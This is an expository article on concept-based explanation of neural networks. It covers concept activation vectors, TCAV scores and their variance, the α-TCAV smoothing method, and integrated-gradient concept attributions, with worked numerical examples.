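# From Single Inputs to Whole Classes: Local and Global Concept Importance in Neural Networks

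## Concepts, classes and attribution to a single input

Concept-based explanation describes what a trained neural network responds to, using people's own words, such as "stripes", "wheels" or "green", instead of the pixels and internal numbers the network computes with. In the standard example, an image classifier recognizes zebras. Stripes have local importance if they helped to produce the answer "zebra" for one photograph, and global importance if they matter to how the network classifies zebras in general. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) gives the medical example of a doctor who may want to know why a model assigned a diagnosis to one patient, and also why it assigns that diagnosis to a whole group of patients. Methods usually compute a concept's importance score for a class by combining its scores for single images, so the meaning of the class score depends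 on how the single-image scores are computed.

### Splitting the network at a layer

A classifier computes in layers, and concept methods begin by choosing one of them. The layers up to and including that one turn an input x into a list of numbers, the activation a = f(x). The remaining layers turn a into one score per class. The class function g_k(a) gives the score for class k, so the score of an input x is g_k(f(x)). This score is a logit, an unbounded number that the network converts into a probability at the end. At the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits, the class function is linear: g_k(a) = w_k · a + b_k, with one fixed weight for each entry of a. At earlier layers it is nonlinear, which causes most of the difficulties with concept scores.

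Activations can be very long. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) count 100,352 numbers after the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a widely used image network, and more than a million in one recent model. Concept methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed combination of entries, which may or may not be a single neuron.

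### Finding the direction of a concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual method. The user collects images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a second set of random images. Some of the paper's experiments needed only 30 pictures from a search engine. The user runs both sets through the network up to the chosen layer and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The concept direction v, or concept activation vector, is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing towards the concept images. The network needs no retraining, and "striped" need not be one of its classes.

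With v in hand, one can nudge the activation of an image a little way along v and watch the class score. The rate of change is the sensitivity of class k to the concept for that image:

$$\nabla g_k(a)\cdot v=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{g_k(a+\epsilon v)-g_k(a)}{\epsilon}$$

A simpler method subtracts the mean activation of the random images from the mean activation of the concept images. Schmalwasser and colleagues instead subtract the mean of both sets combined, which gives the same direction after rescaling to unit length. They found this 46 times faster on average than fitting a support vector machine, the usual linear classifier. The mean-based method and the classifier give exactly the same direction only under strong assumptions, including that activations vary equally in all directions around each mean.

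When the scatter is uneven, the classifier's direction and the difference of means can differ considerably. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the first of two neurons, while the lighting of the photograph adds the same varying amount to both. Subtracting the second neuron from the first cancels the lighting, so the best classifier has weights proportional to (1, −1), even though the concept does not affect the second neuron. If lighting varies in the same way in both image sets, the difference of means is (1, 0), up to sampling error. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested this on image classifiers by producing pairs of images with and without a concept and measuring the true change in activation. In all 13 convolutional layers of one architecture and on three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true change, while the classifier's direction separated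 the two groups better. For sensitivity, closeness to the true change matters more, because a class function that depends only on the second neuron would show a negative sensitivity along (1, −1) to a concept that has no effect on it.

Neither method guarantees that v represents the intended concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a classifier for each of 148 concepts, such as *horse*, and collected images that it had wrongly accepted as containing the concept. They then trained a second classifier for each concept, using those images as its positive examples. Although none of their examples contained the concept, the second classifiers detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifiers and 50% for guessing. An ordinary concept classifier therefore probably relies heavily on context, such as fields and fences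 for *horse*. A difference of means has the same problem, because it includes anything that is more common in the concept images than in the other images.

Algorithms can also extract directions without labels, for example by factorising a matrix of activations. A person then has to work out what each direction represents.

### Attribution to the features of one input

Sensitivity is a rate of change, but people often want to know how much of a prediction's score is due to a given feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of numbers, one per feature, each giving the feature's contribution to the prediction relative to a baseline input x′. The baseline represents the absence of information, such as a black image in object recognition. They require a baseline because, in their view, blaming a cause always involves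 a comparison with the case where it is absent.

Write F(x) for the score of the class in question. *Gradient times input* multiplies each feature by the slope of the score with respect to it, x_i · ∂F/∂x_i. *Occlusion* sets one feature to its baseline value, runs the network again and records how far the score falls. *Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by the distance the feature has moved:

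$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+t\,(x-x')\bigr)\,dt$$

These contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), as the completeness axiom requires. Averaging the slope also gives credit to features that gradient times input misses because the score has levelled off. For example, a score might rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stay flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives the feature no credit, even though the score would be 0 without it. With baseline 0, the average slope is ½, so integrated gradients gives the feature 2 × ½ = 1. Similarly, gradient times input can give stripes no credit when a classifier is already certain that an image shows a zebra, because more stripes would not change the score.

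The *Shapley value* comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint cost among players. Features take the place of players. Add them one at a time in random order, note how much the score changes when feature i arrives, and average over all orders. With n features in a set N, and val(S) for the score when only the features in S are present, the average is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[\mathrm{val}(S\cup\{i\})-\mathrm{val}(S)\bigr]$$

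The Shapley value also satisfies completeness, which is called efficiency in this setting. Integrated gradients is a continuous analogue of the Shapley value that moves all features from baseline to input together in small proportional steps, rather than switching whole features one at a time.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates what each method returns with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. Someone who puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second ends up with 115,000. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the total if it goes into the second investment. Yet the first contributed 105,000 dollars of the outcome and the second 10,000 (the paper misprints this as 1,000). The two rankings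 are opposite, but both are correct, because slopes measure the effect of an extra dollar and contributions measure how much of the outcome came from each investment.

With a baseline of zero, all four attribution methods return 105,000 and 10,000. The slope is the same everywhere, so averaging it changes nothing, and each investment adds the same amount whatever the other one is. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare, which do not include the Shapley value, always coincide on linear models. The agreement ends once features interact. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues point out that integrated gradients and the Shapley value already part ways:

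| Method | C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ | min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope alone | 1.05 and 10 | 1 and 0 |
| Gradient times input | 105,000 and 10,000 | 1 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 105,000 and 10,000 | 1 and 0 |
| Occlusion | 105,000 and 10,000 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | 105,000 and 10,000 | ½ and ½ |

Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller of the two all along the line from the baseline. The Shapley value splits the credit, because whichever feature is added last produces the whole change. Occlusion credits each feature with the full score, because removing either one brings the score to zero, so its contributions add up to twice the score. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between their method and the Shapley value somewhat subjective in this case. They object to the Shapley value on practical grounds, because an image of 100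 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and far too many orders to evaluate, whereas integrated gradients needs between 20 and 300 calls to the network.

The baseline matters even in the linear case. If the baseline is a typical customer who puts 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 500 into the second, integrated gradients attributes 0 to the investor's first investment, although it is the larger one, and 5,000 to the second. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that an all-zeros baseline can also give odd results in linear models, because what zero means depends on how the feature happens to be encoded.

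Shapley values also depend on what it means for a feature to be "absent". *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which made Shapley values popular for explaining models, proves that only one additive attribution satisfies a short list of reasonable properties, but the theorem assumes that a definition of absence has already been chosen. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) compared two definitions on a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features. Replacing absent features with baseline values gave the seven no credit. Averaging the model's output over patients who matched on the features present gave them some credit, because they correlate with features the model uses. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that no attribution method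 is free of such assumptions, so a ranking means little unless its author states those assumptions.

All these formulas also apply at an intermediate layer of the network, with x replaced by the activation a, F by the class function g_k, and the baseline input by a baseline activation.

### Why concept scores can be averaged over a class

An obvious way to get from a feature's importance for single inputs to its importance for a class is to take the mean. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) defines a global Shapley value this way, as the expected local value over the distribution of inputs. The definition makes sense for a table of patients, because a column such as "blood pressure" records the same quantity in every row.

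A pixel has no fixed meaning across images. The pixel in row 40, column 60 may show an ear in one photograph of a cat and a sofa in the next, so its average contribution over a thousand cat photographs describes only a position in the frame. Kim and colleagues illustrate this problem with two heatmaps of cat pictures, one of which has brighter ears. To decide how much ears matter for the class *cat*, a person has to look through the pictures one by one and form an impression.

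A concept direction v stays the same from image to image. The sensitivity to v is one number per photograph, wherever the stripes appear, and these numbers are comparable as long as v represents the same thing in each photograph. One can average them, or count the positive ones, as Kim and colleagues do for the TCAV score. The sensitivity can still depend on position, because a convolutional layer's activation has separate entries for each location, and a direction that a classifier fits to all of these entries has separate weights for each location. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that classifiers designed to ignore position gave directions that matched their concepts better.

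The meanings of "importance" are easiest to distinguish when class scores are linear in the concepts. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, study networks whose last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of concept values. They define a concept's global importance for a class as its weight, and its local importance in an image as that weight times the concept's value there. A high value means that the network detects the concept strongly, but the concept barely affects the score if its weight is near zero. Ancona and colleagues use the terms differently, calling slopes "local" and contributions "global", though both describe a single input.

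### Encoded, used in this prediction, used for the class

Whether a layer encodes a concept is separate from whether the concept affects any prediction. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) uses the accuracy of the classifier that separates concept from non-concept activations to assess encoding, and the sensitivity to assess use. Given the horse experiment, high accuracy is weak evidence even for encoding. A concept that a layer does encode may also not affect the output. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell horizontal from vertical bars, which were red or green at random. The network made no errors on new images and did not need colour to classify them, yet they could still read the colour from its activations.

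Language models show the same separation. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which internal features of Gemma-2-2B feed a classifier for toxic content and which feed the choice of the next word. Deleting features that served only the toxicity classifier cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the word. When they deleted features that served only the word choice, the word changed every time and the toxicity score barely moved. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where deleting classifier-side features changed the word in 25% of cases. The test covers only the next word, so a concept that appears unused could still influence later text.

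A concept's use in one prediction can also differ from its use for a class. In one experiment, Pahde and colleagues added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin cancer dataset to encourage a classifier to treat timestamps as a sign of melanoma. Suppose it does, the class function is linear, and a timestamp adds 5 to the melanoma logit. The timestamp's contribution is then 5 in 1% of the melanoma images and zero in the rest. The average is 0.05, which would put timestamps near the bottom of a ranking by average contribution. The sensitivity, however, is positive in every melanoma image, because adding a timestamp would raise the image's melanoma score.

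## The TCAV score: counting positive sensitivities across a class

The TCAV score of a concept is the share of a class's images for which a small step along the concept direction would raise the class score. The timestamp in the melanoma example would get the maximum TCAV score of 1. Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, which stands for "Testing with Concept Activation Vectors".

### The procedure

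To find out whether stripes matter to the class *zebra*, a user goes through four steps:

1. Choose a layer and fit the concept direction v from images of stripes and random images.
2. For each image labelled "zebra", compute the sensitivity of the zebra logit to v.
3. Count the images with a positive sensitivity and divide by the number of zebra images.
4. Repeat the first three steps with fresh random images, and test whether the scores differ from those of a meaningless direction.

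With X_k for the set of images labelled k, the third step gives

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_k(v)=\frac{\bigl|\{x\in X_k:\ \nabla g_k(f(x))\cdot v>0\}\bigr|}{|X_k|}$$

A score near 1 means that the concept raises the model's output for the class on almost every image, and a score near 0 usually means that the concept lowers it on almost every image. A score around 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect.

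Kim and colleagues applied the procedure to two widely used image networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Some results were unsurprising, such as the high scores for red in fire engines and stripes in zebras. Others pointed to biases in the networks, such as a high score for the concept "female" in the class *apron*. For *dumbbell*, "arms" scored higher than the other concepts, which fits an earlier observation that pictures generated to activate a network's dumbbell neuron tend to include an arm holding the dumbbell.

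The researchers also tested a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. At grade 1, the TCAV score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight at grade 1.

Many of these results come from a variant called relative TCAV, in which images of other concepts replace the random images. To get a relative direction for stripes, the user separates striped textures from dotted and meshed ones. A high score means that the zebra logit rises as an image becomes more striped and less dotted or meshed. This can happen because stripes raise the logit or because dots or meshes lower it, so the score depends on which other concepts the user picked.

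### Testing against random directions

Any two sets of images yield a direction, even if both are random. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues typically fit 500 directions for the same concept, each with different random images, and run a two-sided t-test of whether the mean score differs from 0.5. They halve the significance threshold to allow for multiple tests. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. Among the concepts that passed, "striped" always ranked highest.

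Schrouff and colleagues noticed that the released code compares the concept's scores with those of directions fitted to random images, instead of with the fixed value 0.5. They also found that a concept irrelevant to the network rarely scores around 0.5 in a single run. It usually scores close to 0 or 1, and can flip from one to the other when the direction is refitted. This is expected if the gradient of the class function points roughly the same way for all images of the class, because any direction then gets the same sign for nearly all of them. At the penultimate layer the gradient is identical for all images, so the score can only be 0 or 1. A score of 1 from a single run is therefore weak evidence, since about half of all random directions would also get it.

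Running the procedure 500 times does not fully solve this. If every run gives 0 or 1, a test at the usual 5% threshold, halved to 2.5%, is significant once about 55% of the runs agree. All the runs use the same concept images, so any chance bias in that set, such as too many outdoor photographs, shifts every direction the same way. The test can then reject a mean score of 0.5 when the concept has no effect. In Schrouff and colleagues' network, which sorted bars by orientation, colour was significant in two of three layers even though the network did not use it.

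Schrouff and colleagues propose a permutation test instead. They resample the example images 100 times. For each resample, they fit a direction using the true labels, "concept" and "not concept", and ten more using shuffled labels. They keep a concept direction only if fewer than 5% of the shuffled ones separate new images as well as it does. Passing this test shows that the layer encodes some difference between the two sets of images. To judge whether the network uses that difference, they compare the concept's scores with those of the shuffled directions.

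### What the sign leaves out

Kim and colleagues count the signs of the sensitivities because the result is easy to interpret, though they note that one could also take the sizes into account. Sensitivities also have no natural unit. In ResNet50, Schnoor and colleagues found typical values of about 0.001 in an early layer and 0.01 in a late one, so raw averages from different layers are not comparable.

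But concepts with very different effects can get the same score. If the zebra logit rises by 5 for each unit of stripes and by 0.01 for each unit of grass, both concepts score 1. Schrouff and colleagues found this in the class *basketball*, where ball, hoop, floor and jersey all had a TCAV score of 1. When they measured contributions instead, the ball came first, followed by the hoop, then the floor and the jersey. The concepts for perceived gender and race also had high TCAV scores, 0.85 and 0.91, but their contributions were indistinguishable from those of shuffled directions.

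A TCAV score of 0 is also ambiguous. A sensitivity of exactly zero does not count as positive, so a concept that has no effect on the class score for any image gets the same TCAV score as one that lowers it for every image.

The sign of an image's sensitivity can also depend on whether the user differentiates the class's logit or its probability. Kim and colleagues use the logit. Suppose a network gives an image a 60% probability of being a zebra and a 40% probability of being a horse, and moving along some direction raises the zebra logit at a rate of 1 and the horse logit at a rate of 3. The image counts as positive for *zebra* because the zebra logit rises. But the horse logit rises faster, so the zebra probability falls, with a derivative of 0.6 × 0.4 × (1 − 3) = −0.48.

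### Saturation

Like gradient times input, a sensitivity can miss a concept that has already had its effect. For example, the zebra logit might rise from 0 to 5 as the amount of stripes goes from 0 to 1, and then fall by 0.1 for each further unit. If every zebra photograph has 2 units of stripes, each has a logit of 4.9, all of it contributed by stripes relative to a baseline without them. But the sensitivity is −0.1 in every photograph, so the TCAV score is 0, and a user would conclude that stripes count against *zebra*.

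If the curve went flat at 5 instead of falling, the score would still be 0. If it kept rising by 0.1 per unit, the score would be 1. The contribution of stripes is about 5 in all three cases. Counting signs protects against partial saturation, because a slope of 0.001 counts as much as a slope of 5, but it makes the score depend entirely on whether the nearly flat part of the curve rises or falls.

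A large sensitivity is also an unreliable measure of a concept's role. Schrouff and colleagues note that a step along the concept direction might raise the prediction from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9, and we cannot tell which from the derivative alone.

### Noise in the concept direction

Testing the same concept on the same network with different random images gives different directions and scores. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a user might get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, and draw contradictory conclusions. They studied how this variation depends on N, the number of random images, while keeping the concept images fixed. Random images are easy to get, but Broden, a widely used collection of concept images, has only about 50 per concept on average.

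When the concept direction is a difference of means, its variance is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of independent random images. This is because the mean of the concept images stays fixed and only the mean of the random images varies. Wenkmann and Garreau prove the same rate for logistic regression, a common way to fit the direction, under mild conditions on the activations. As N grows, the fitted direction v_N approaches a limit v_∞, and √N(v_N − v_∞) approaches a normal distribution. The sensitivity of any one image is a weighted sum of the entries of v_N, so its variance also falls as 1/N.

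The limit v_∞ still depends on the particular concept images, so a different set of 50 pictures of stripes would give a different limit. If concept images and random images vary equally, the total variance of a difference of means is proportional to 1/50 + 1/N. Increasing the number of random images N from 50 to 5,000 therefore only roughly halves the variance. Reducing it much further requires more concept images.

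Wenkmann and Garreau tested the theory on image classifiers, a model that predicts income from census data, language models, and models that combine images and text. They varied N from 10 to 300, fitted 50 directions at each value, and repeated everything ten times. They conclude that the variance of the direction falls approximately as 1/N in all these settings, but their fitted curves show it falling at different rates. Over this range, a pure 1/N law would reduce the variance by a factor of 30. For an early layer of ResNet-50, the fitted curves imply a factor of about 21 for the difference of means, 7 for logistic regression, and only 1.6 for the linear support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV implementation. Training that classifier involves randomness that more images do not remove, which may account for part of the remaining variance.

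### Why the class score may not settle

Wenkmann and Garreau found that in most of their settings, the variance of the TCAV score levelled off or hardly fell as N grew, even though the direction became more stable. They attribute this mainly to images whose sensitivity is close to zero.

If an image's sensitivity would be μ without noise, and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ/√N, then the sign is wrong with probability Φ(−√N|μ|/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. When |μ| is a tenth of σ, this probability is 16% with 100 random images and 0.1% with 900. When |μ| is a hundredth of σ, reducing it to 0.1% takes 90,000 random images. If μ is exactly zero, the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative however large N is, so its variance stays at ¼ (counting positive as 1 and negative as 0).

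These errors do not average out over the class, because every image is scored with the same direction v. Suppose 20 of 100 zebra images are borderline. If their signs flipped independently, they would add only 0.0005 to the variance of the class score. If their gradients are similar, all 20 flip together and the score changes by 0.2, which adds 0.01 to the variance, twenty times as much.

How serious this is varies a great deal between models. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted curves of the form a/N + b to the variance of the TCAV score, where b is the part that more random images do not remove:

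| Model and layer | Method for the direction | Fitted variance of the score | Standard deviation left at large N |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer 2 | Logistic regression | 0.0396/N + 0.0013 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-50, layer 2 | Difference of means | 0.0429/N + 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| BERT (text sentiment), layer 4 | Logistic regression | 0.329/N + 0.0226 | 0.15 |
| Income model, hidden layer, "female" | Support vector machine | 1.53/N + 0.0533 | 0.23 |
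| Income model, same layer | Difference of means | 1.81/N + 0.0003 | 0.02 |

A standard deviation of 0.04 would rarely change a conclusion about stripes and zebras, but one of 0.23 could easily turn a score of 0.7 into 0.5. For the income model, switching to the difference of means removes nearly all of the remaining variance, so that variance depends on how the direction is fitted and not only on borderline images.

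### Averaging over several runs

The usual remedy is to split the random images into s batches, fit a direction with each batch, and average the s scores. Schnoor and colleagues call this Multi-TCAV. Since the batches are independent, the variance of the average falls as 1/s. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed this by dividing 2,000 random images into more and more batches. They recommend a single run with the difference of means and as many random images as possible for users who need the direction itself, for example to remove a bias from a model. For stable TCAV scores, for example to rank concepts, they recommend averaging several runs with a modest number of images each.

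Schnoor and colleagues disagree with the second part. Smaller batches give noisier directions, which produce more wrong signs and so move the average towards ½. They analyse the trade-off for a single fixed image, whose estimated sensitivity S follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²/N, where N is now the total number of example images.

Suppose √N μ/σ = 0.4, so the true sensitivity is 0.4 standard errors above zero. A direction fitted to all the examples gives a positive sign with probability Φ(0.4) = 0.655. If a positive sign counts as 1 and a negative sign as 0, the variance is 0.655 × 0.345 = 0.226. With five batches, each direction uses a fifth of the examples, and the true sensitivity is only 0.4/√5 = 0.179 standard errors above zero. Each batch then gives a positive sign with probability 0.571, and the average of the five has a variance of 0.571 × 0.429/5 = 0.049.

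Splitting has removed almost four fifths of the variance, but it has also moved the mean further from 1, the value that a noise-free direction would give. The mean squared distance from 1, which reflects both effects, is 0.345 for the single run and 0.233 for the five batches, so splitting helps here. It does not help much, though, because always answering ½ would give 0.25. With a signal five times as strong, the single run does better, at 0.023 compared with 0.065 for the five batches. Splitting therefore helps with borderline images and hurts with clear ones, and a class usually contains both.

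### A smooth score in place of the sign

Schnoor and colleagues propose *α-TCAV*, which fits one direction to all the examples and replaces the jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve, Φ. An image with sensitivity S contributes Φ(αS), which is close to 1 when S is clearly positive, close to 0 when it is clearly negative, and close to ½ when it is near zero. The parameter α sets how steep the curve is. As α grows, the score approaches the ordinary TCAV score, and as α shrinks to zero, every image's contribution approaches ½.

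They single out two values of α. The first, α = √N/σ, gives the calibrated version by dividing the estimated sensitivity S by its standard error. Φ(αS) is then the probability that the true sensitivity μ is positive given S, if all values of μ were equally plausible beforehand.

The other value of α reproduces the mean of Multi-TCAV. Suppose we know the sensitivity S from the full set of N examples, but not how the examples were divided into s batches. The sensitivity from any one batch of n = N/s examples is then normally distributed around S with variance (σ²/n)(1 − 1/s), so the probability that it is positive is Φ(αS) with α = √(N/(s − 1))/σ. This probability is the Multi-TCAV score averaged over all the ways the batches could have turned out. It has the same mean as Multi-TCAV, and its variance cannot be larger because it leaves out the randomness of one particular split. With five batches,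 this α is half the calibrated one.

For the image with a signal of 0.4, their formulas give the following values:

| Score | Mean | Variance | Mean squared distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, hard sign | 0.655 | 0.226 | 0.345 |
| Multi-TCAV, five batches | 0.571 | 0.049 | 0.233 |
| α-TCAV, matched to five batches | 0.571 | 0.031 | 0.215 |
| α-TCAV, calibrated | 0.611 | 0.078 | 0.229 |

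The matched version has about a third less variance than Multi-TCAV and needs one fitted direction instead of five. The calibrated version is more decisive but more variable. No value of α is best for every signal strength.

### From one image to the class

The standard error of the sensitivity differs from image to image, because each image has its own gradient. Schnoor and colleagues estimate the covariance matrix Σ of the concept direction once. For image i, with gradient z_i and sensitivity S_i, the standard error is τ_i = √(z_iᵀΣz_i). The class score is the average over the m images of the class:

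$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Setting κ = 1 gives the calibrated version, and κ = 1/√(s − 1) gives the version that matches Multi-TCAV with s batches. An image with a gradient of zero contributes ½, so the score also distinguishes a concept with no effect from one with a negative effect.

When the CAV is a difference of means, S_i/τ_i is the statistic of an ordinary two-sample test. The test compares the activations of the concept images and the random images after projecting both onto the gradient of image i. S_i is the average projection of the concept images minus that of the random images, and τ_i is the standard error of that difference. Φ(S_i/τ_i) is therefore one minus a one-sided p-value.

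Scaling each image separately matters because differences between images are not noise. One zebra photograph may have a sensitivity of 3 and another −3, both known almost exactly. An earlier version of the paper estimated noise from the spread of sensitivities across the class, which would make both values appear highly uncertain. The current version advises against that method.

Schnoor and colleagues prove that the matched version keeps its advantage for whole classes. It has the same expected score as Multi-TCAV and no larger variance, even though all images share one direction. The proof assumes that the direction is normally distributed and that Σ is known, but in practice the user has to estimate Σ.

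Neither version makes the score of an exactly neutral concept converge as N grows. If μ = 0, the ratio S_i/τ_i has a standard normal distribution for every N. For one image, the calibrated score is then uniform between 0 and 1, like a p-value when there is no effect, so its variance is 1/12 however many examples the user collects. This is a third of the hard sign's variance of 1/4. With five batches, the matched version's variance stays at about 0.032, against 0.05 for Multi-TCAV. The variance would fall to zero only if α stayed fixed as N grew, and the score would then no longer be a calibrated probability.

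### Results on bird images

Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on CUB-200-2011, a set of bird photographs labelled with species and attributes. They kept the representations of a pretrained ResNet-18 fixed and trained a nonlinear classifier on them three times, with different random seeds. They then scored ten attributes for ten species, using 40, 160 or 400 example images to fit each direction. They redrew the examples 250 times for each setting, and Multi-TCAV used five batches.

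The matched version had the lowest variance and stayed close to the mean of Multi-TCAV, as the theory predicts. Ordinary TCAV was the most variable at every sample size. The order of the concepts hardly changed. The rank correlation was close to one between the matched version and Multi-TCAV, and between the calibrated version and ordinary TCAV. Smoothing therefore mainly affects how reliable a score is, and has little effect on the ranking of well-separated concepts.

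In the earlier version of the paper, which tested three textures on ResNet-50, one α-TCAV estimate took about 2 seconds, compared with about 11 seconds for Multi-TCAV with 50 batches. A gentle curve with a fixed steepness cut the variance to between 8% and 13% of Multi-TCAV's, but it pulled the scores towards ½.

The bird experiment also revealed an error that smoothing cannot correct. An attribute such as a particular wing colour is common in some species and rare in others, so a direction fitted to all birds with that attribute partly reflects their species. Schnoor and colleagues therefore built two reference directions from a separate set of images. The pooled reference compared all birds with the attribute to all birds without it. The balanced reference made the same comparison within each species and then averaged over species. The two references often disagreed considerably about the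 share of a class's images with a positive sensitivity. The calibrated version agreed best with the pooled reference, while the matched version generally agreed better with the balanced one.

The error of some smoothed class scores, measured against the balanced reference, rose slightly with more example images because the estimated direction was converging to the pooled direction instead of the balanced one. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) identifies further systematic problems. A concept's direction can be inconsistent across layers, overlap with the directions of other concepts, and depend on where the concept appears in the image. Each of these problems can make TCAV scores misleading without causing variation between runs.

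### Confidence in a sign is not size of effect

α-TCAV does use the size of each sensitivity, but only relative to its standard error. Suppose stripes have a sensitivity of 5 with a standard error of 1 in every zebra image, and grass has a sensitivity of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.01. Both ratios are 5, so both concepts get a calibrated score of almost exactly 1, although stripes move the logit a hundred times as much.

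More example images shrink the standard errors, which pushes the score toward 1 for any concept with a slight but consistently positive effect. Smoothing also doesn't help with saturation. In the example where the zebra logit peaks and then declines slightly, a precise estimate of the −0.1 slope gives a score near 0, with high confidence, for a concept that contributes 4.9 to the logit.

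## Integrated gradients along a chosen concept direction

To avoid the saturation problem, Schrouff and colleagues replace the sensitivity with a contribution. They apply integrated gradients to the activation and keep only the part along the concept direction. They call the result Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS).

### How ICS is computed

For an image with activation a, a baseline activation a′ and a concept direction v of length 1,

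$$\mathrm{ICS}_k(v)=\bigl[(a-a')\cdot v\bigr]\int_0^1\nabla g_k\bigl(a'+t\,(a-a')\bigr)\cdot v\;dt$$

The first factor is the displacement, or how much further the image lies along v than the baseline. The integral is the average sensitivity on the straight line from the baseline to the image. In the earlier saturation example, every zebra photograph had 2 units of stripes, a logit of 4.9 and a sensitivity of −0.1. With a baseline that differs only in having no stripes, the displacement is 2 and the average sensitivity is 2.45, so ICS is 4.9.

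A concept's score for a class is its mean ICS over the images of that class. ICS explains the predicted probability instead of the logit, so a value of 0.3 attributes 30 percentage points of that probability to the concept. Computing ICS takes dozens of gradients per image instead of one.

A positive ICS, unlike a positive sensitivity, can mean either that the image has more of a helpful concept than the baseline or that it has less of a harmful one. If the baseline is fixed, reversing v flips the sign of both factors in ICS, so their product stays the same. "Striped" and "not striped" therefore get the same ICS, while their sensitivities have opposite signs.

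### Removing a concept from the activation

The integral disappears if the baseline is the image's own activation with some of the concept taken out, a′ = a − λv. The displacement is then λ, and the path runs exactly along v. By the chain rule, the class score on this path changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,g_k(a'+t\lambda v)=\lambda\,\nabla g_k(a'+t\lambda v)\cdot v$$

The right-hand side is what ICS integrates from t = 0 to t = 1, so

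$$\mathrm{ICS}_k(v)=g_k(a)-g_k(a-\lambda v)$$

ICS is then the drop in the class score when the user subtracts λ units of the concept, provided v has length 1. Otherwise, the formula gives that drop multiplied by the squared length of v. Computing ICS takes two runs of the upper part of the network and no gradients.

The result depends heavily on λ, the amount subtracted. For a very small λ, ICS is approximately λ times the sensitivity, and saturation is a problem again. For a very large λ, Schrouff and colleagues warn, the prediction can change so much that every direction looks relevant. A fixed λ also subtracts the same amount from an image full of stripes as from an image with none, so the result measures sensitivity to a large step more than the contribution of the stripes in the image.

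Their "concept-occluding" baseline chooses λ for each image so that the activation moves along v to the boundary of the classifier that defined the concept. An activation on that boundary is classified as neither having nor lacking the concept, which is not quite the same as lacking it.

### Why the contributions of chosen concepts do not add up

Write Δ for a − a′ and G for the average gradient along the path, so that ICS is (Δ·v)(G·v). Take a full set of directions e₁, …, e_d that are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, one for each dimension of the activation space. Summing their ICS values gives

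$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\Delta\cdot e_i)(G\cdot e_i)=\Delta\cdot G=g_k(a)-g_k(a')$$

The first equality is the usual rule for computing a dot product in any perpendicular coordinate system. The second is the completeness axiom for integrated gradients. The total is therefore correct for any such set of directions, whether or not people can interpret them.

Attributions to concepts that people choose need not add up to the change in score, for two reasons. A dozen concepts cannot span a space of 100,352 dimensions, so part of the change is attributed to none of them. The concepts also overlap. Suppose the class score is a₁ + a₂, the activation is (2, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), so the score rises by 3. A concept with direction (1, 0) gets an attribution of 2. A related concept with direction (0.6, 0.8) has a displacement of 2 and a slope of 1.4, so it gets 2.8. The two attributions add up to 4.8,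 which is more than the total rise of 3.

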